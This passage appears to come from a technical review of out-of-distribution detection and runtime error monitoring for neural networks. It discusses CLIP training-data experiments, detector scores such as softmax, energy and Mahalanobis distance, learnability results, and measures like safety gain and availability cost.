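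A better test controls the training data. CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match pictures with captions, can classify a picture by choosing the class name that fits it best. It became known for doing well on sketches and paintings, which classifiers trained on ImageNet photographs handle badly. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) examines whether CLIP does well on drawings because it generalizes from photographs or because it saw many drawings in training.

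Earlier work by some of the same researchers had given a misleading answer. They found that CLIP still did well after they removed training pictures that closely resembled the test pictures, but this left other sketches in the training data. At least 6.4% of the remaining pictures, or about 11 million, were what they call renditions, meaning sketches, paintings, clip art and similar images with simplified textures.

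This time they set out to remove the whole style. They labelled 19,000 pictures from the web collection by hand, used most of them to train classifiers that separate photographs from renditions, and set strict thresholds, so that about 98% of the pictures accepted as photographs in a validation set really were photographs. This left 57 million photographs. They then trained CLIP models from scratch on training sets of equal size and tested them on cleaned versions of standard test sets:

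| Training pictures (57 million in each case) | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random sample of the web collection | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

CLIP lost more than half its accuracy on renditions when they were left out of its training data, but it lost none on photographs. The proportional loss was about the same with 4 million training pictures as with 57 million, so more photographs did not make up for the missing style. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that training on web data "merely creates the illusion" of OOD generalization.

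That wording slightly overstates the results. An accuracy of 17.8% is far above chance on tests with hundreds of classes, so some of what the models learned from photographs carried over to drawings. Models trained on more photographs also needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on them. The models here were much smaller and less accurate than the best ones in use, although the stable ratio across training sets gives some reason to expect the same pattern at larger scale.

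The experiment supports the premise more directly than most of the others because it changed only the training data and kept the same test pictures and type of model. It also complicates the premise for models first trained on web data. If engineers adapt such a model to find runways using only pictures taken in clear daylight, their own data contains no fog, but the web data almost certainly does. Miller and colleagues still called the task-specific data "in-distribution" in such cases, but noted that additional training data changes what the term means.

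### Language models and new combinations

An input can be unfamiliar to a language model even when all of its parts are familiar. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) studied chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. They trained their models from scratch on an artificial task so that they would know exactly what the models had seen.

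Each question gives a short string of letters and two operations to apply in turn. One operation replaces every letter with the one 13 places along in the alphabet, so ABCD becomes NOPQ. The other moves the first letter to the end, so ABCD becomes BCDA. The model must write the string after each operation. Either operation can be used at each step, so there are four possible pairs.

A model was right 100% of the time on pairs of operations from its training data. When trained on three pairs and tested on the fourth, it was right only 0.01% of the time, even though its training had included both operations. The intermediate string was always correct, and the error came in the last step. For example, when the missing pair was the alphabet operation used twice, models tended to finish with the other operation, as in the most similar pair in their training data. Given ABCD, they would correctly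 write NOPQ, but then OPQN instead of ABCD.

Models could also reach the right answer through the wrong steps. The two operations give the same result in either order, so models trained on one order got every final answer right when asked to use the other. But their intermediate strings were wrong every time, because they still applied the operations in the order they were trained on.

Accuracy also fell when strings were one letter longer or shorter than in training. Zhao and colleagues found similar patterns in models with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters, and in existing models with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters that they fine-tuned. They conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is a "brittle mirage" beyond the training distribution, and that its success depends on the distance from the training data, whatever the model's design or size.

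The experiments don't justify such a general conclusion. If the missing pair is the alphabet operation used twice, then in the three remaining pairs that operation, when it comes first, is always followed by the other one. A model can therefore fit the training data perfectly without using the second instruction in those cases. This is the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues described, and it is hard to avoid with only two operations. A model trained on hundreds of operations in thousands of combinations would have had to learn to use both instructions. The models also learned a missing pair quickly once it made up about 0.015% of the fine-tuning data. Zhao and colleagues list as limitations that the task is artificial and that nobody outside the companies knows what large commercial models were trained on.

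A proof from November 2026 is hard to reconcile with their conclusion. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, 2026) reports that a research system from the startup Physical Superintelligence, running a non-public Anthropic model, proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing theory, on the third day of a run. The proof did not exist before then, so it could not have been in the model's training data. Scott Aaronson, one of the two researchers the conjecture is named after, reports in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that the proof has a certificate from the proof-checking program Lean and that human experts have worked through and understood it.

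The proof and the four-letter puzzle in Zhao and colleagues' test are both new combinations of familiar parts. Every step in the puzzle was familiar, and the proof's definitions and individual steps presumably resemble ones in published mathematics, yet models failed only on the puzzle. Familiar parts are therefore not enough to show that the proof is near the training data. If people call an input near whenever a model succeeds and far whenever it fails, the claim that models fail far from their training data cannot be wrong and predicts nothing. Testing the claim requires choosing a measure of distance before anyone sees the results.

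The two results also measure different things. A system that works for three days can try many approaches, and a proof checker can reject the bad ones, so one success shows what the system can find. Zhao and colleagues counted how often a model's only answer was right. That rate is the relevant one for runtime monitoring, because a car or an aircraft acts on the network's answer without a proof to check.

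The evidence indicates that performance tends to fall as inputs move further from the training data, but how much it falls depends on the shift, the model and the measure of distance. Results from one network or benchmark are therefore weak evidence about another. To justify a monitor by this tendency, engineers need to measure how their own network's errors rise under the shifts they expect, and whether errors rise with the distance the monitor computes.

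## What existing detectors measure

Most detectors score an input using a network trained for another task, such as telling cats from dogs. The score may be the network's confidence or a distance between its internal features. Li and colleagues argue that these scores don't measure whether an input came from another distribution, and that better formulas cannot fix this. Their experiments support much of the argument, though the same scores work well for some kinds of unfamiliar input.

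### Five scores for one picture

Suppose a network that classifies pictures as cats or dogs reduces each picture to two numbers, its features. For simplicity, these are also its raw outputs for "cat" and "dog". The features average (4, 0) for training pictures of cats and (0, 4) for training pictures of dogs. Within each class, the two features vary independently, with variances of 1 and 0.25 respectively. The network now receives a picture of an aeroplane, with features (3, 1).

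Maximum softmax probability, the score that Hendrycks and Gimpel tested in 2016, is the network's confidence in its chosen label. Subtracting it from 1 makes the score rise with abnormality:

$$s_{\text{MSP}}(x) = 1 - \max_k p_k(x)$$

The softmax function turns the outputs 3 and 1 into 88% for "cat" and 12% for "dog", so the aeroplane scores 0.12. The score measures how unsure the network is about which known label applies. If an aeroplane's features are more typical of cats than of dogs, the network therefore labels it a cat with fairly high confidence.

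The energy score, which Liu and colleagues proposed in 2020, uses the raw outputs f_k before the softmax:

$$s_{\text{energy}}(x) = -\log \sum_k e^{f_k(x)}$$

For the aeroplane, this is −log(e³ + e¹), or −3.1. Raising both outputs by 10 would lower the energy to −13.1 but leave the confidence at 88%, because the softmax depends only on the difference between the outputs. Energy therefore measures how weakly the network responds to an input across all its labels. A strong response for a wrong label still makes the input look normal.

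Mahalanobis distance uses the features h. It measures how far they are from the nearest class average μ_c, relative to how much the training features vary:

$$s_{\text{Maha}}(x) = \min_c \, (h - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu_c)$$

The covariance matrix Σ contains the variances. The aeroplane's squared distance from the average cat is (3 − 4)²/1 + (1 − 0)²/0.25 = 5, and its squared distance from the average dog is 45. The score is the smaller distance, 5. A low score means that the features are typical of some known class, even if the picture looks nothing like that class.

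A nearest-neighbour detector uses the distance from h to the k-th closest training example instead of class averages. If k = 1 and the closest example is a cat at (3, 0.5), the aeroplane scores 0.5. With this method a class can have any shape in feature space, but the system has to store the features of its training pictures. A low score means that the network gives the input nearly the same features as some training picture.

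The last score is the negative log-likelihood, −log p(x), under a generative model of the training data. Engineers usually train this model on the pictures, but a simple version can use the features instead, with one bell-shaped density around the average cat and another around the average dog, each given half the total probability. The aeroplane then has a density of 0.013 and a score of 4.3. The score measures how low the training distribution's density is at that point, and does not depend on how likely the point is under any other distribution.

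Now take an ordinary photograph from the same source as the training pictures that happens to show a cat and a dog together. Suppose its features are (2, 2) and the closest training example is 1.8 away. The table compares it with the aeroplane and with a typical cat at (4, 0):

| Score (higher is more abnormal) | Typical cat | Cat and dog together | Aeroplane |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − maximum softmax probability | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
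| Energy | −4.0 | −2.7 | −3.1 |
| Mahalanobis distance (squared) | 0 | 20 | 5 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Negative log-likelihood | 1.8 | 11.1 | 4.3 |

By all five scores, the in-distribution photograph is more abnormal than the aeroplane, so any threshold that rejects the aeroplane also rejects the photograph. These numbers are invented, but similar failures occur in real networks.

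### When the features do not separate the inputs

Li and colleagues trained a network to classify the aeroplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10 with 95% accuracy, then used Mahalanobis distance to detect images of dogs as out-of-distribution. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing. The network's features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats, because nothing in the training had required it to tell the two apart.

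A detector can fail because the features lack the necessary information or because the score uses them badly. To separate these causes, researchers trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, on the features of both in-distribution and OOD images, then measured its AUROC on held-out images of both kinds. They call the oracle's shortfall from a perfect AUROC irreducible error, because no real detector can train on the OOD images it will face.

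A linear oracle doesn't set a limit for every detector, because a more flexible classifier might find a difference that a linear one misses. In practice this may not matter much. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, trained both kinds of classifier on the features of image networks. The linear classifier had an average AUROC of 0.989 on ImageNet and 0.945 on CIFAR-100, and a small neural network had 0.991 and 0.942.

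The other cause is that most feature directions are irrelevant to a given kind of OOD input and add noise to the distance. Li and colleagues pooled the in-distribution and OOD features, kept only the directions in which the pooled features varied most, and chose the number that gave the best result. This raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. But the directions that helped with one OOD dataset made detection worse on others, so engineers cannot choose the right ones without knowing what the OOD inputs will be.

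An oracle trained and tested on the same OOD dataset has a further advantage, because it can learn to recognize that dataset. Lee and Kang measured this by training their linear classifier on several OOD datasets and testing it on one they had left out. Its AUROC fell from 0.989 to 0.917 on ImageNet and from 0.945 to 0.747 on CIFAR-100. A formula that used no OOD data scored 0.891 on ImageNet and 0.808 on CIFAR-100, so on CIFAR-100 it did better than the classifier trained on other OOD datasets.

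This suggests that much of the oracle's advantage over existing detectors comes from information about one dataset, which a better general-purpose score could not recover. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) reports a similar gap in 19 tests on seven datasets. A classifier trained with OOD labels had an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector fitted only to in-distribution data closed the gap.

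### Confident about new classes, unsure about familiar ones

Confidence-type scores are also unreliable because a network's confidence can be higher on an unfamiliar image than on a familiar one. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, and people accept more than one label for them. Li and colleagues found that networks are much less confident on these photographs than on other in-distribution ones. The AUROC for separating the multi-object photographs from ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs from classes outside the thousand in ImageNet, was only about 0.6.

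ImageNet networks were as confident about pictures of striped textures as about ordinary photographs, so every confidence-based score performed close to chance at telling the two apart. A small network trained to tell cars from trucks also labelled dogs as trucks, and its confidence scores for the dogs overlapped entirely with those for real trucks.

To measure how common such errors are, they tested 14 ImageNet networks on three OOD datasets: ImageNet-OOD, Textures and the nature photographs of iNaturalist. The average FPR@95 was 66.5% for maximum softmax probability and above 60% for energy, the largest raw output, and entropy, which measures how evenly the probabilities are spread.

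Their language example is harder to interpret. It uses BART, a language model trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On SNLI, a dataset of sentences based on image captions, FPR@95 was at least 95%, which is no better than rejecting 5% of all inputs at random. But SNLI has the same three labels, so BART may have answered many of those examples correctly. Accepting them is an error only if the detector is meant to detect the change of source.

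### Outlier exposure and other repairs

One common remedy is to show the network some OOD examples during training. In outlier exposure, engineers add a second term to the usual loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\, \ell(f(x), y) \; + \; \alpha \, \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D_{\text{out}}}\, \ell(f(x'), u)$$

Here ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, which is lowest when the network's probabilities match the target. The target is the label y for an ordinary picture and u, an equal probability for every class, for an outlier x′. The weight α sets how much the outliers count.

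Training with outliers improves detection on standard tests. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, it raised a CIFAR-10 network's AUROC on the harder OOD datasets from 0.880 to 0.948, while accuracy on ordinary test images fell only slightly, from 95.1% to 94.6%. The method helped mainly when the test OOD images resembled the training outliers.

Li and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with and without outlier exposure and tested them on covariate shifts, including corrupted images and photographs of the same classes from other collections. Outlier exposure reduced accuracy on these by more than 10 percentage points, a loss that ordinary test images may not show. A likely reason is that a network trained to be unsure about a wide variety of pictures also becomes unsure about familiar objects when they look different. For a system that has to work in fog, this could cause more errors than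 the better detection prevents.

Adding an "other" class has a similar limit. One network was trained to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It put bottles and cans in "other" but failed to put hamsters and mice there, because they are more like porcupines than like any of the "other" examples.

Another approach measures disagreement between several networks trained on the same data. Li and colleagues object that this disagreement reflects a shortage of training data. With unlimited in-distribution data, uncertainty about the weights would disappear, but aeroplanes would still be unfamiliar to a network trained on cats and dogs. In their demonstration, a model with uncertainty only in its last layer got worse at detection as the training data grew. The objection is less convincing for whole networks, because networks that agree everywhere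 on the training distribution can still disagree elsewhere, a problem called underspecification.

Detection improves with larger models, but slowly. The largest model tested was a version of DINOv2, an image model trained without labels on a huge collection of pictures. With its features, the oracle's error on ImageNet-OOD was still over 5%, and the best real detector did worse. Some other models showed a sudden improvement on ImageNet-OOD, but their earlier training had included ImageNet-21K, the collection from which ImageNet-OOD takes its pictures, so the supposedly new classes were not new to them.

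### High likelihood for the wrong inputs

Generative models can also fail as detectors, even though they learn the training distribution directly. The density-ratio argument implies that p(x) alone doesn't determine whether an input is more likely to have come from another source, and a model that fits the training data more closely can be less accurate at detecting out-of-distribution inputs.

Li and colleagues show this with training data drawn from N(0,1) and OOD data drawn from N(2,1). A perfect model of the training density has an AUROC of 0.86, below the best possible value of 0.92. A model centred on −100 fits the training data very poorly but reaches 0.92, because its OOD score rises steadily with x, as does the ratio of OOD density to training density.

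They found the same conflict when they fitted a bell-shaped density to each class in the features of an ImageNet network. They gradually replaced the measured covariance with one that treats every direction alike. The fit to ImageNet got worse at each step, while detection of ImageNet-OOD improved.

Part of the problem is that a good generative model captures distinctions irrelevant to the OOD inputs of interest. Suppose the goal is to detect pictures of cars, and the training pictures are half dogs of 1,000 breeds and half cats of 10 breeds, with all breeds equally common within their species. Each dog breed is then 100 times rarer than each cat breed. A model that has learned the breeds tends to score every dog as more abnormal than any cat, and this difference doesn't help it detect cars.

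Generative models can also restore unfamiliar pictures accurately, so a low error doesn't always mean a picture is familiar. Li and colleagues tested a diffusion transformer, a model that generates pictures by removing noise, trained only on ImageNet. They used its error at removing noise as the detection score. The score did reasonably well on iNaturalist but failed badly on Textures, because the model often restored noisy pictures of textures accurately without having trained on them.

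In *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, Bomatter and Gouk (2026) trained a generative model on recordings of brain activity and then altered the test recordings. When they filtered out the higher frequencies, the AUROC of likelihood fell to 0.016, which means that a filtered recording almost always had a higher likelihood than an ordinary one. A different test on the same model can correct this error.

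Typicality, which flags unusually high or low log-likelihoods, had an AUROC of 0.975 on the same recordings but only 0.559 on a slight change of sampling rate. Li and colleagues object that typicality also depends on an arbitrary choice of what to measure. In a high-dimensional normal distribution, for example, the centre has a very atypical distance from the origin but a perfectly typical average coordinate.

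The most successful score in the EEG study was Signal in the Noise, which Bomatter and Gouk had developed with a colleague. The generative model converts each recording into a set of numbers, and the detector tests whether they look like random noise from a normal distribution, as they should if the recording resembles the training data. The detector's AUROC was 0.990 on the filtered recordings and 0.947 on recordings with a slightly different sampling rate.

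The EEG results are consistent with the failure on textures. The EEG tests changed the signal's statistics, which generative models capture well, whereas detecting a new kind of object may depend on what the picture shows.

### Shifts that detectors do catch

The EEG study is also some of the better evidence against the general criticism, because it measured whether detection helped. Its classifier, which sorts recordings into normal and abnormal, was right on 80.5% of unaltered recordings. Accuracy fell to 67.5% when half the recordings had the wrong sampling rate. Bomatter and Gouk used Signal in the Noise to reject inputs, with a threshold chosen from in-distribution data alone. The detector rejected about half the inputs, and accuracy on the rest was 80.7%.

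Rejecting the least confident 11% instead raised accuracy only to 69.3%. Scores from the classifier were close to chance at detecting most of the altered recordings, which supports Li and colleagues. Confidence still helped find ambiguous recordings among the unaltered ones.

Feature distances can respond to unfamiliarity too. Balachandran found a benchmark of scanned documents that treated memos as OOD even though the network had trained on them. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.555 on the memos. Retraining the network without memos raised the AUROC to 0.937. The memos were the same in both tests, so the difference came from the training data. The three-class network that confused dogs with cats presumably had fewer useful features, and Li and colleagues agree that pre-training on many classes generally improves detection.

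How well detectors do on new classes depends mostly on how similar those classes are to the known ones. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) collected 655 mislabelled ImageNet photographs that belong to none of its thousand classes, such as a fish called a Denison barb labelled "electric ray". They tested 21 detectors on a strong ImageNet classifier. The best FPR@95 for each dataset was 1.2% for photographs of plants, 16.9% for NINCO (a hand-checked set of new classes) and 65.0% for the mislabelled photographs.

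These figures are optimistic, since nobody can pick the best detector for inputs that have not yet arrived. The classifier had also trained on the larger ImageNet-21K. Even so, an FPR@95 of 1.2% means a detector can be very good at catching some new classes.

Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested models that compare a picture with written class names. These can flag a picture as OOD if it matches a name outside the thousand known classes better than it matches any known one. FPR@95 averaged 58.6% over eight models when a language model suggested the outside names, and fell to 13.8% with the correct names of the new classes. As with the oracle, the models' features contained most of the necessary information, but using it required knowing the new classes in advance.

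The ranking of detectors is also unstable. Zhang and colleagues compared about 40 methods and found that none was best overall. The two methods that did best on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet did much worse on transformers, a different type of network. In the full-spectrum tests, which penalize detectors for rejecting covariate-shifted images, most methods lost more than 10 AUROC points.

Even a change in training method can affect how well a detector works. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 networks with the same design and training images but different training methods. On average, detection improved as network accuracy rose to about 76%, the accuracy of the standard network, and declined slightly above that. No detector was best for every network, so engineers who retrain a network to make it more accurate need to retest its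 detector.

### What an algorithm can learn without OOD examples

These results leave open whether a better algorithm could detect every kind of OOD input using in-distribution examples alone. Fang and colleagues studied this mathematically in 2022. Suppose a share α of inputs is OOD, and let h be a rule that accepts or rejects each input. Its risk is

$$R(h) = (1-\alpha)\, R_{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha\, R_{\text{out}}(h)$$

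where R_in is the share of in-distribution inputs that h rejects and R_out the share of OOD inputs that it accepts. Detection is learnable if some algorithm, given enough in-distribution examples, almost always finds a rule whose risk is close to the lowest possible. It must do so for every pair of distributions under consideration.

Without assumptions about the OOD data, no algorithm can reliably learn the best detection rule from the training data. For example, suppose the training data come from N(0,1) and half of all inputs are OOD, drawn either all from N(2,1) or all from N(−2,1). The best rule rejects everything above 1 in the first case and everything below −1 in the second, with a risk (error rate) of 16% in each. The training data are identical in both cases, so an algorithm can't tell which rule to use. Any single rule has a risk of at least 22% in one of the two cases, however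 large the training set.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) proves that detection can be unlearnable even when in-distribution and OOD inputs never overlap, which disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. The proof also covers algorithms that may use as many examples as they need.

For example, suppose that in-distribution inputs can be any number between 0 and 1, and OOD inputs lie outside that interval. The best rule accepts the whole interval. Now suppose that in-distribution inputs come from a list of a million numbers scattered across the interval, and OOD inputs come from another such list. After 100 examples, the two cases almost always look the same, but in the second case the same rule would accept every OOD input. More examples would eventually reveal repeated numbers, but a longer list could then make the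 algorithm fail again.

The positive results depend on ruling out such cases. If every OOD input is more than a distance τ from every possible in-distribution input, the algorithm can accept everything within τ of a training example. It then never accepts an OOD input, and it rejects fewer in-distribution inputs as the training set grows. This algorithm is the nearest-neighbour detector with k = 1 and a threshold of τ. Garov and Chaudhuri prove similar results for densities that change smoothly, and for training distributions that have a density and fill a convex region.

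Even when detection is "learnable", it can require an enormous number of examples. In 20 dimensions, a ball ten times as wide as the region around one training example has 10²⁰ times its volume. If ordinary inputs filled that ball evenly, the detector would need about 10²⁰ examples to accept most of them. Real data are far less spread out, and Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that such favourable properties may explain why detectors do reasonably well on benchmarks.

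Restricting the detector to a convenient family of functions doesn't remove the difficulty. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) proves that, under certain conditions and for distributions that do not overlap, detection is learnable only if the family contains every possible function, except perhaps the one that rejects everything.

### Rare inputs and false alarms

False alarms far outnumber real detections when OOD inputs are rare. Suppose a system processes 100,000 inputs, of which 100 are OOD, and its threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs. It rejects 5% of the 99,900 in-distribution inputs, producing 4,995 false alarms. If its FPR@95 is 60%, slightly better than the average Li and colleagues measured for maximum softmax probability, it catches 40 of the OOD inputs and misses the other 60.

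| FPR@95 | OOD inputs caught | OOD inputs missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40 | 60 | 4,995 | 0.8% |
| 1.2% | about 99 | about 1 | 4,995 | 1.9% |

The second row uses the best result of Rozumnyi and colleagues, for photographs of plants. The detector catches nearly every OOD input, but about 98% of its alarms are still false, because the threshold fixes the number of false alarms. To reduce false alarms to 100, engineers would have to set the threshold to accept 99.9% of in-distribution inputs. The detector would then miss more OOD inputs, and FPR@95 doesn't measure how many.

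If the network is right on 98% of ordinary inputs and the score is unrelated to its errors, about 4,895 of the 4,995 false alarms discard a correct answer.

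## Detecting unfamiliar inputs versus detecting errors

When a detector rejects a familiar input, researchers count the rejection as a false alarm, even if the network's answer was wrong. Guérin and colleagues argue from such cases that a runtime monitor should aim to catch the network's errors rather than out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. OOD detection became a stand-in for error detection because researchers assumed that a network answers correctly on inputs like those in its training data.

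Researchers don't need to use OOD detection as a stand-in for error detection, because they can measure error detection directly. They can run the network on labelled test images and count the errors a monitor catches as easily as the OOD images it catches.

### Model scope

Let Ω(x) be the correct answer for input x. The model scope of a network f is the set of inputs that it gets right:

$$\mathcal{D}_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

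An ideal error monitor rejects every input the model gets wrong and accepts every input it gets right. Guérin and colleagues call the task of imitating that monitor out-of-model-scope (OMS) detection. An ideal OOD detector instead rejects every input outside the in-distribution set, however engineers define that set.

Each network has its own scope and so needs its own error monitor, whereas the ideal OOD detector depends only on the training data.

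OMS and OOD detection are two ways of grading a monitor, and the methods themselves need not differ. Researchers can grade a confidence score or a feature distance under either. The ideal monitors disagree in two of the four possible cases:

| Input | Network right | Network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | both accept | only the error monitor rejects |
| Unfamiliar | only the OOD detector rejects | both reject |

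Suppose the runway network draws its box in the wrong place on a clear daylight picture. The picture is familiar, so an ideal OOD detector accepts it and the error reaches the rest of the aircraft's systems. If the network finds the runway correctly in fog, which is unfamiliar, the same detector discards a usable answer.

If an input belongs to a class that a classifier was not trained to recognize, any label the classifier assigns is wrong. Even when all unfamiliar inputs come from new classes, the classifier can mislabel familiar ones.

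### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

To compare monitors, engineers need to count both kinds of disagreement. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures based on what happens to the system after each prediction. The safety return R^S scores how safe the system is afterwards, and the mission return R^M scores how much of its job it gets done. For a network f, a monitor m and an imaginary network f* that is always right, the measures are averages over the inputs met in operation:

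$$SG = \mathbb{E}\big[R^S_{(f,m)} - R^S_f\big], \qquad RH = \mathbb{E}\big[R^S_{f^*} - R^S_{(f,m)}\big], \qquad AC = \mathbb{E}\big[R^M_f - R^M_{(f,m)}\big]$$

In the simplest case, every error of a classifier is equally harmful. The safety return is then 0 if the monitor accepts a wrong answer and 1 otherwise, and the mission return is 0 if it rejects a right answer and 1 otherwise. The averages become shares of all inputs:

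- Safety gain (SG) is the share that are errors caught by the monitor.
- Residual hazard (RH) is the share that are errors it misses.
- Availability cost (AC) is the share that are correct answers it rejects.

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the network's error rate.

Suppose a network processes 10,000 images. Of these, 9,000 are in-distribution, with an error rate of 5%, and 1,000 are OOD, with an error rate of 40%. The network makes 450 errors on the in-distribution images and 400 on the OOD images. A perfect OOD detector rejects exactly the 1,000 OOD images, so it catches 400 errors, misses 450 and discards 600 correct answers.

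The table compares it with an invented error monitor that catches 60% of all errors and wrongly rejects 4% of correct answers:

| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct answers rejected | SG | RH | AC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 850 | 0 | 0 | 0.085 | 0 |
| Perfect OOD detector | 400 | 450 | 600 | 0.040 | 0.045 | 0.060 |
| Imperfect error monitor | 510 | 340 | 366 | 0.051 | 0.034 | 0.037 |
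| Perfect error monitor | 850 | 0 | 0 | 0.085 | 0 | 0 |

The imperfect monitor does better than the perfect OOD detector on all three measures. But it would score lower on any OOD benchmark, because it rejects only 876 images and so accepts at least 124 of the OOD ones.

The result depends on the numbers chosen. If a share α of inputs is OOD and the network's error rates on familiar and unfamiliar inputs are e_in and e_out, the share of errors that a perfect OOD detector catches, called its recall, is

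$$\text{recall} = \frac{\alpha\, e_{\text{out}}}{\alpha\, e_{\text{out}} + (1-\alpha)\, e_{\text{in}}}$$

Its precision, the share of its rejections that are errors, is e_out. In the example, recall is 47% and precision is 40%. If only 1% of the images were OOD, recall would drop to 7.5%. OOD detection is a good substitute for error detection when the network is almost always right on familiar inputs and almost always wrong on unfamiliar ones, and when unfamiliar inputs are common enough to account for most of the errors.

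### How a perfect OOD detector performs on errors

Guérin and colleagues tested OOD detection as a stand-in for error detection, using DenseNet and ResNet networks on three image datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (house numbers). They paired each dataset with nine OOD sets, giving 27 pairings. Three of the nine sets contained new classes, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated test images, and three contained adversarial attacks, which are small deliberate changes that make a network fail.

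A simulated perfect OOD detector used the known labels to reject every OOD image and accept every image from the test split. When the OOD images came from new classes, the detector's median recall, the share of the networks' errors that it rejected, was below 0.93 over 18 experiments. Recall was lower for altered images and attacks, and the networks had correctly classified many of the images that the detector rejected in those cases.

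The formula explains much of the result for new classes. Every answer on a new class is wrong, so with equal numbers of familiar and new images the recall is 1/(1 + e_in). *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (Dang, Delmas and colleagues, 2024), which used networks from the same source, reports a DenseNet accuracy of 93% on CIFAR-10 and 73% on CIFAR-100. The recall is therefore about 0.93 for CIFAR-10 and 0.79 for CIFAR-100.

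An equal mix of familiar and new-class images favours the OOD detector. If one image in a thousand belonged to a new class, a perfect detector would catch only 1.4% of the CIFAR-10 network's errors. Even with a network that is 98.8% accurate, as newer ones are on CIFAR-10, it would catch only 8% of errors at that rate, compared with 99% in an equal mix.

Which monitor looked best also depended on whether the aim was to detect errors or OOD images. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors across the 54 combinations of OOD set and network. Outside-the-Box, which draws boxes around the features of the training images and rejects any input that falls outside them, had the highest recall for errors but not for OOD images. ReAct, which caps unusually large activations before computing a score, had a clearer benefit for errors than for OOD images. A team choosing a monitor from OOD results could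 therefore pick one that catches fewer errors.

For the monitors that needed a threshold, these comparisons used the one that best balanced precision and recall. In practice, a team would have to choose a threshold before knowing which inputs will arrive.

### Fitting the monitor and choosing its threshold

Engineers usually fit a monitor to all the training images because they take these to define what is normal. But networks get some of these images wrong. The ResNet in these experiments misclassified 127 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. If the monitor is meant to catch errors, those 127 are examples of what it should reject.

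A few misclassified training images can greatly affect Outside-the-Box, because the most extreme training examples determine the edges of a box. Guérin and colleagues fitted a simple version of it with and without these images. Leaving them out raised average recall from 0.75 to 0.77, while precision stayed at about 0.68. The improvement was consistent enough to rule out chance, but it was small compared with the variation between test scenarios, across which recall had a standard deviation of 0.18. They tested no other monitor this way, because the others needed a threshold.

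Dang and colleagues studied the threshold itself, with 24 monitors and nine threats for each. A threat here means a new class, a covariate shift or an attack. They tuned each threshold on one of four sets of labelled images:

- familiar images only
- familiar images and examples of the threat used in the test
- familiar images and examples of the eight other threats
- familiar images and examples of all nine

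Tuning needs a number to maximize. A common choice is F1, which combines precision and recall, but it can reward a monitor for rejecting everything. If two thirds of the tuning images are errors, a monitor that rejects them all has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.67 and a respectable F1 of 0.8. In 116 of 864 early experiments, tuning by F1 produced a threshold that rejected every test image. The researchers then tried rebalancing the tuning set, and also replaced F1 with the g-mean:

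$$\text{g-mean} = \sqrt{\text{recall} \times \text{specificity}}$$

Specificity is the share of correct answers that the monitor accepts. A monitor that rejects everything has zero specificity, so its g-mean is also zero.

Thresholds worked best when the tuning set included the threat used in the test. This is a problem for a safeguard against unforeseen inputs, because engineers who had examples of the threat could add them to the network's training data instead. Adding the other eight threats to the tuning set did not give the same benefit. When the coming threat was unknown, tuning on familiar images alone, using the g-mean, worked best. This also gave a better balance than the usual rule of accepting 95% of correct answers, although that rule rejected fewer correct answers.

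### Model-specific OOD detection

In *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, Averly and Chao (2023) reached nearly the same position as Guérin and colleagues but kept the name OOD detection. Under their definition, a detector should accept every input the deployed classifier gets right and reject the rest, whether the classifier fails because of a new class or a change of style, or simply makes a mistake on a familiar input.

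Older conventions then become special cases. Rejecting all covariate-shifted images makes sense if the classifier is always right on familiar images and always wrong on shifted ones, and accepting them all makes sense if it is always right on both. Real classifiers fall in between: on a set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet classified 36% correctly, and a CLIP model of similar design classified 61% correctly.

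Averly and Chao also used each network's confidence as an OOD score, with a threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary ImageNet images. The detector accepted 72% of the renditions for the ResNet and 92% for CLIP. If the aim is to reject every rendition, CLIP looks worse, although it classified far more of them correctly. The detector did badly at rejecting errors for both networks. At least 35% of all the renditions were misclassified but accepted for the ResNet, and at least 32% for CLIP, even if the detector accepted every correctly classified rendition.

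Of the five scores compared, plain confidence was generally best at detecting errors on known classes, in both familiar and shifted images. No single score was best for detecting new classes. More accurate classifiers usually made errors that were easier to detect, but one ResNet-50 trained with a newer recipe had higher accuracy and errors that were harder to detect.

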